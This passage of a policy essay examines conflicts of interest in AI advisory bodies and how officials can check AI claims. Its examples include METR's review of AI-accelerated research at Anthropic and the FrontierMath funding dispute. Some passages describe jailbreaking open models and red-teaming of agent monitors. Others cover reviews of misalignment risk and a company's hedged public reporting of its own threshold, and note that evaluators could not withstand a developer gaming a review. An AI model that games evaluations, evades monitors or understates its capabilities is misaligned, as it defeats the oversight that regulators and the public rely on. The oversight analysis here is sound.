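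Tucker and colleagues also proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money was linked to a particular piece of work.

The five critics have stakes of their own, most of which they declared. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, which might make her protective of the idea or disappointed by the result. The critics' laboratory receives grants from the European Union, and they complained that the panel had undervalued existing rules, including the EU's AI Act. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Tatjana Titareva, another of the critics, also co-wrote *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) with members of the Center for AI and Digital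 Policy, which campaigns on AI rules. These stakes do little to weaken the main criticisms, because anyone can check the report for the amounts and declarations.

A further challenge came on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not mean admitting that anyone's judgement was impaired. A tie to a company's funder is also less direct than a tie to the company. For each tie, an official would want to know whether the donor still gains when the company does well, and whether the panel member needs the donor's money. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic has a financial stake in its success, but one who made a gift to OpenAI when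 it was only a charity may not.

Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations for conflicts of interest before nominating them to the panel, and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. This covers the interests members had when they joined, but would not by itself catch a member who took a consulting job in the second year of a three-year term. Before relying on the 2027 report, a government could ask the co-chairs for the panel's current written policy on conflicts and a list of the sections from which members had recused themselves.

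Officials should also avoid confusing the panel with the similarly named AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency convened in July 2026. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is a co-chair. According to Common Dreams, its members include Amazon's chief executive and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The commission can tell governments what companies want, but treating its views as independent science makes little sense.

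### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

Like the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report* reviews AI research. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the British government has supported the work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated representatives to comment on drafts, but the writers kept the final say over the text.

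Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, had authority over its scope and the selection of its writers and senior advisers. This makes the report more independent of governments than an IPCC summary, but it also makes the choice of chair unusually important. If Bengio preferred researchers who shared his worries about catastrophe, comments from 30 countries might correct individual sentences without changing the overall emphasis. He might equally have picked people who disagreed with him. Readers can judge this best by looking up the writers' earlier work.

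In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Quebec. In its notice, the government cited "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Kahl accepts the practical reason, which was that the chair needed writers who answered to him and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed conflicts of interest first, as British law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister answered that the law required it only to confirm that the assessment existed.

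In July 2025 Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute runs with partners. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. In October 2026 a member of the Lords asked what part the board had played in funding decisions, what its members had declared, whether any had recused themselves, and how much LawZero had received.

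The government replied that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The grant goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. The government did not address declarations or recusals in its reply.

Keeping the board out of decisions on individual grants removes the most obvious risk. But advisers also guide the fund's research priorities, and they may later apply for money to work on a topic they helped to prioritise. The fund opened its first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. Kahl found no answer on whether they had, and made no allegation against him. If 60 projects share £27 million, the average grant can't exceed £450,000. LawZero's is larger than the average, but a project that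 has to pay staff for 21 months could reasonably cost more than most.

Bengio is also a member of the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl mainly worries that each institution may check its own appointment or payment without considering how Bengio's roles interact. He expects Britain to ask whether an expert's other roles affect the job it is giving him, but not to audit Canada's appointments.

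Governments may also overestimate the strength of the evidence if they treat these bodies as independent. Suppose the UN panel, the international report and the EU panel agree about a danger, but the correlation between their errors is 0.5 because they share members and sources. By the formula for combining correlated experts, the three together are worth about 1.5 independent reports. Earlier appointments may also help people get later ones. When Britain named Bengio as chair, it listed his place on a UN advisory board among his credentials.

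### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires a panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, chooses up to 60 experts for the panel. Candidates must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, so the four employees of big companies who sit on the UN panel could not serve on the EU one while they kept their jobs.

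The experts must not take instructions from anyone, and each must make a public declaration of interests. The Commission's AI Office must also have procedures for preventing and managing conflicts of interest. These rules meet most of the requests Tucker and colleagues made of the UN. Their main gap is that independence from providers does not cover everyone with money at stake. An investor in AI companies, or a foundation that owns their shares, might not count as a provider, so the AI Office has to use the declarations to identify experts' ties to such investors and foundations.

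The panel is less clearly independent of government, since the Commission picks its members and runs the AI Office, which they advise. The experts' strongest power is to send the office a formal alert when they suspect a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the office then decides what to do. This arrangement could work well as long as the Commission wants to know about dangers. If the Commission was trying to attract AI investment, it might prefer experts who rarely sent alerts, and an outsider comparing their declarations of interests would find nothing wrong.

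### Presidential advisers in Washington

The United States has a different system for advisers inside government. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the person responsible for appointing them can waive the ban after judging that the interest is too small to affect their work. In 2025, the White House gave David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a waiver for each. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in those fields.

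In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that the government job had cost him money. These counts are a poor measure of his stake in AI, since many of the investments were small holdings through his venture capital firm and a large share of software companies now have some tie to AI. But the public filings did not give the remaining value of his investments, so outsiders could not check whether the stakes were as small as the waiver required. Under the National Academies' rules, a single relevant shareholding worth more than $15,000 would normally have kept him off a committee.

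He accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. As an investor in hundreds of young technology companies, he would gain if state governments passed fewer AI laws. He may still have been right about Anthropic, whose own stake was larger, but an official could not treat him as a neutral judge of the company.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has even closer links to the industry. In March 2026, Donald Trump appointed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen to it, among others. The government can grant waivers to members of such councils if it decides that its need for their services outweighs the conflict of interest. The Academies make a similar exception for unavoidable conflicts.

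Trump has since asked this council for a report on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Huang has dismissed the idea of an AI doomsday, and Andreessen's firm helps fund the campaign against strict AI laws. If the council nevertheless warned of serious danger, its warning would deserve a great deal of attention, whereas Congress would learn very little from a reassuring report.

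### When testers report to the White House

The same Associated Press story also covered the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a part of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. Its staff are civil servants, so they should have fewer ties to AI companies than the president's council does, but their independence from the White House is in question. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had asked officials at the center to report to it informally.

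A separate report supports part of this account. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a story in The Information, which cited a White House official. The story said three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the centre's director was hired and then fired within days.

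The centre was never fully independent of the president, because the commerce secretary works for him. Some people think moving closer to the White House could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The administration also has its own stake in the findings, because it wants the US to lead in AI and has asked companies to police themselves. A finding that a leading model was unsafe could embarrass it on both counts.

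The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is worrying even though nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Members of Congress started asking why in August, and by November the White House had not answered reporters' specific questions about the centre. While the reports stay private, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the administration tells the public. Wherever the centre's senior staff work, Congress could require it to publish each assessment within a fixed time, with dangerous technical details removed.

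## Checking the claim instead of the expert

Officials who can't settle whether an adviser is independent can sometimes check what the adviser claims. How far this is possible depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What an official still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The Riemann hypothesis is true | The checking program, and that the formal statement matches the famous one |
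| Test that outsiders can repeat | A downloadable model obeys harmful requests | That the test measures something important |
| Test that needs the developer's permission | Monitors can catch an unreleased model misbehaving | The tester, and the developer's choice of what to show |
| Developer's own figures | AI agents complete 46% of certain research tasks | The developer |
| Forecast | AI will escape human control | The forecaster's judgement, until the date arrives |

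### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic listed on the stock market, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had solved it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The company had a large stake in people believing the proof, since a famous result makes its product look powerful.

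Outsiders could check the proof without taking the company's word for it. Alpöge wrote it up as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version of it with his own computer checks.

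Two things could still go wrong with a proof like this. The kernel could have a fault, which is why people run more than one checking program. The statement at the top could also differ subtly from the real Riemann hypothesis, but it is short enough for a specialist to check. A legislator can't do either check, but she knows that any mathematician, including those at OpenAI, could become famous by exposing a mistake.

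The computer check covers only the theorem. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Lean can't confirm how the two divided the work, so readers rely on his account. An official who wants to know what AI can do in mathematics without Alpöge's guidance needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test that other people can run.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

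Anyone with enough computing power can test a model if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In 2025 the US government's testing centre used a common trick to get round the safeguards of American models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government had a stake in the result, but a university in Singapore, for example, could check it by downloading the same DeepSeek model and trying its own requests.

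Some public evidence bears on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on the same hardware, and they publish the code behind each record. In April 2026, METR sorted the improvements by whether they came from humans or AI agents. Anyone can repeat that analysis, though a model that trains in minutes may be a poor guide to models that take months.

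Public data can also mislead when no one intends it to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of 8 times a year in the first part of 2026. Total growth would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was growing any faster, because OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times.

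### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Officials have good reason to want a firmer answer. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, leaving governments less time to respond. The answer might also change experts' minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* commits its author to shortening his forecasts substantially if the speed-up turns out much larger than he expected. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it were smaller.

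Three organisations gave partial answers in November 2026. METR, the nonprofit that tests new models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI described its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold that its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress.

| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on itself | Anthropic's filing |
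|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | METR, with Anthropic's data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Data | Test scores, computing power, staffing, surveys, about 15 interviews | Use of AI agents, researchers' time, code, experiments, test scores | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |
| What outsiders can't see | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The internal tasks, so nobody else can rerun them | The internal forecasts |
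| Who gains if people believe it | Anthropic's shareholders, and METR, whose work would seem more urgent | OpenAI's investors | Anthropic's shareholders |
| What an official may conclude | Progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up | Agents do some research tasks well and others badly | Anthropic expects a large speed-up |

METR had by far the best access of any outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

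Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. All these figures are above 1, so an official can be more confident that progress has sped up than that it has doubled.

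The cause is harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Officials therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point they most want to know.

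One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR's staff had not expected the result. People who look for a danger they already believe in are more likely to find one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that the staff had not expected it. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

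OpenAI's figures measure something narrower. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI could have published only the 79%, so including the failures counts slightly in its favour.

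A success rate doesn't measure how much faster research gets. Suppose tasks of this length take up half of a researcher's week, and agents now do 46% of them without taking any of her time. She saves 23% of her week and can work about 1.3 times as fast. The gain is smaller if she has to check everything the agents produce, and larger if they also run experiments she would never have had time for. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise because they have learned what agents are good at. OpenAI itself had warned in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration*, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures of this kind.

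OpenAI's stake doesn't clearly favour one answer. Fast research impresses investors, but it also strengthens the case for a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

Anthropic's filing contains the boldest claim and the least evidence. In its first amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it told them that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure.

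Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's policy lets it count expected progress as well as observed progress. An official who read only that the company had "met" a threshold might mistake a forecast for a measurement. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing like this, so the company has a reason to be careful, but they would struggle to prove that it never expected the progress. Investors might also welcome the news. Mowshowitz thinks the company's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

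Cotra shows how a few steps of reasoning can turn a measurement into a much less certain claim. She starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power is growing at its old rate, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the increase in researchers' work must be the square of the increase in the pace of improvement, or four to nine times as much work. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that researchers are doing about ten times as much work.

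Each step is reasonable, but no outsider can check the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds instead of half, the range of four to nine would fall to roughly three to five. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and notes that it's close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With that extrapolation, she moves from the third row of the first table to the last.

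### What access adds and what redaction removes

METR's access added detail to the answer and also changed it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with no lasting change of pace. The company's unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

Through its access, METR also saw what Anthropic had left out of its public statements. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one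 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had already crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

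On 20 October METR had published a review of another part of the same report, on whether Anthropic's models might pursue aims that nobody intended. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was low. METR's best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. Policymakers therefore can't assume the risk will stay low as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

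Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator or a rival expert can learn of this conclusion but can't judge whether METR read the examples correctly, which rules out the kind of challenge that exposed errors in other fields.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who could only read the company's documents would have had to conclude that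 Anthropic had not shown its claim to be true.

### Evaluators who need permission

METR can do this work only while developers give it access. A company that dislikes a harsh review can decline the next one, and an evaluator who expects this has a stake in staying on good terms. The published record suggests that METR is still willing to criticize developers. Besides its criticism of Anthropic, it reported in October that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But outsiders see only the reviews that companies agreed to, so they can't tell which questions no one investigated.

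The reviewers also can't easily catch a company that sets out to deceive them. METR admitted when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

METR has since won better terms on secrecy. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This lets an official distinguish harmless redactions from serious ones. For example, after METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. In the November assessment, by contrast, the redactions covered most of the best evidence.

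Funding can cause disputes even over tests with clear right answers, as it did with the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI, a research group, built them to track AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

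OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, accepted that not telling the contributors sooner had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch used a different selection of problems, and OpenAI had probably given the model more computing power in its own test. The dispute did reveal a tradeoff in designing such tests. Publishing the questions lets anyone repeat the test but also lets developers train on the answers, while keeping them secret means outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. Epoch's solution was to hold back some problems that OpenAI had never seen, which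 works as long as the developer doesn't choose them.

Standards for evaluators are still mostly recommendations. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes that evaluators form professional bodies, which would vet their members, keep a public register, investigate complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. It also suggests that evaluators' contracts let these bodies see confidential information about clients, so that they could check a review like METR's without the company having to publish its secrets. Technology companies are among the Partnership's founders and members, but this proposal would expose them to more scrutiny.

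The European Union goes further with its 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal.

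These standards cover how evaluators should behave more than who should choose them. Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, sets out how the company selects outside reviewers, what access they get and what it may redact. A government could instead pick the evaluator from a register, guarantee access by law and collect the fee from the company, so the evaluator would have no reason to fear losing the next job.

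### Expertise inside government

Congress could also look at the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should want to see METR's full report. But most members would not be able to interpret several hundred pages about training runs, so they would need staff who could.

Britain has gone furthest in hiring such people. In 2023 its government set up the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models, in some cases before their release. In 2024 the institute published Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use for free. This moves some claims up the ranking, because a university can run a similar test on any model it can access and compare the results. The institute has relied on agreements with the companies to test unreleased models, so it has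 some of METR's problems too.

The institute also hires from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. In the United States, Paul Christiano joined the government's testing centre as head of AI safety in 2024. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had founded the group from which METR later split off. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, moved in the other direction, leaving in early 2025 and joining Anthropic soon afterwards.

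None of this shows that anyone went easy on a company, and a government that refused to hire former employees would have trouble finding testers. But a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic in two years has a reason to keep its good opinion, and a declaration form that covers current shares and past jobs won't reveal it. Governments could require testers to wait about a year before joining a company whose models they have assessed, and bar them from testing a recent employer's models. They would then have to pay more to avoid losing applicants. The US centre's small budget and its closeness to the White House make that harder.

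From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for congressional committees. The office had a staff of roughly 200 at its largest and a budget of about $20 million a year towards the end. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board, so neither party could easily make the office its ally. The office usually set out options instead of recommending one.

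In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile shield. Carter, who had access to classified material, concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. Pentagon officials objected, but the office stood by the paper. Few legislators could have reached that judgement themselves, and most of the people who could worked for the government or its contractors.

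The office was also slow. A full study often took more than a year, and a committee might have voted before it was finished. A new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995 during a round of budget cuts, and some members thought the office had leaned towards the Democrats. A modern version would need to answer some questions in weeks, because a report on AI models that took 18 months would describe systems that nobody used any more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work, and Congress never repealed the law that created the old office.

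### The case for giving up on choosing between experts

In-house staff don't remove the need for trust, since a legislator has to believe them instead of the witness. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks no method of choosing between experts removes that need. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he accepts that the signs Goldman and others recommend, such as agreement and track records, point towards reliable experts, but argues that applying them properly takes expertise.

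Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they are independent, but all scientists depend on one another. A biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust and drops whole lines of research because her colleagues have. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether such deference is healthy or excessive. Conflicts of interest are also hard for outsiders to judge. Climate sceptics who take oil money accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and Levy doubts that a novice who was really unsure whom to believe could weigh one pressure against the other.

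Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgement on another field, as when a physicist rules on economics. Such judgements are unreliable, and Levy argues that a novice's must be at least as unreliable. In his view, people who check credentials or funding are only extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will believe a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will believe its guests. Both have followed the advice to check credentials, so following it can't be what makes one of them right.

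In the dispute over whether AI will cause human extinction, Hinton and LeCun both have credentials and allies, and each side can explain away the other's motives. A legislator who sides with one of them is probably following a view of technology she held before the hearing.

Levy says that if a track record could settle a question, people would already have used it. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. It is less plausible for many disputes about AI, which are only a few years old, and new results keep arriving. For example, anyone can now use the FrontierMath scores of September 2026 to judge who had underestimated AI, but those scores did not exist in 2025.

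He also sets a very high standard by asking whether the signs can show that one novice trusts well and another badly. An official often needs much less, such as a reason to raise her estimate of a danger from 10% to 20% and ask for another test. An undisclosed consulting fee can be that reason, and she can confirm it from public records without knowing any computer science.

The Riemann proof is a harder case for Levy than it first appears, even though a legislator who accepts it is trusting the people who ran the checks. Levy thinks the two sides of other disputes are in the same position, but the two sides of a dispute about a Lean proof are not. Lean's kernel will reject a false proof even if the person defending it has a doctorate, rich backers and a loyal audience.

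Levy's novice also has only an ordinary person's resources, whereas a committee can demand documents, commission tests and hire staff. He does see a role for such power. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations developed ways to guarantee the quality of goods, and he wants something similar to make reliable sources of information easier to recognise. He admits that whoever ran such a system might abuse it. Somebody would also still have to decide which sources were reliable, which was the original problem.

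Some rules avoid most of that difficulty. A legislator can require evaluators to say when a redaction affects their findings, or require that some test questions be kept from developers, without knowing whether Anthropic or its critics are right.
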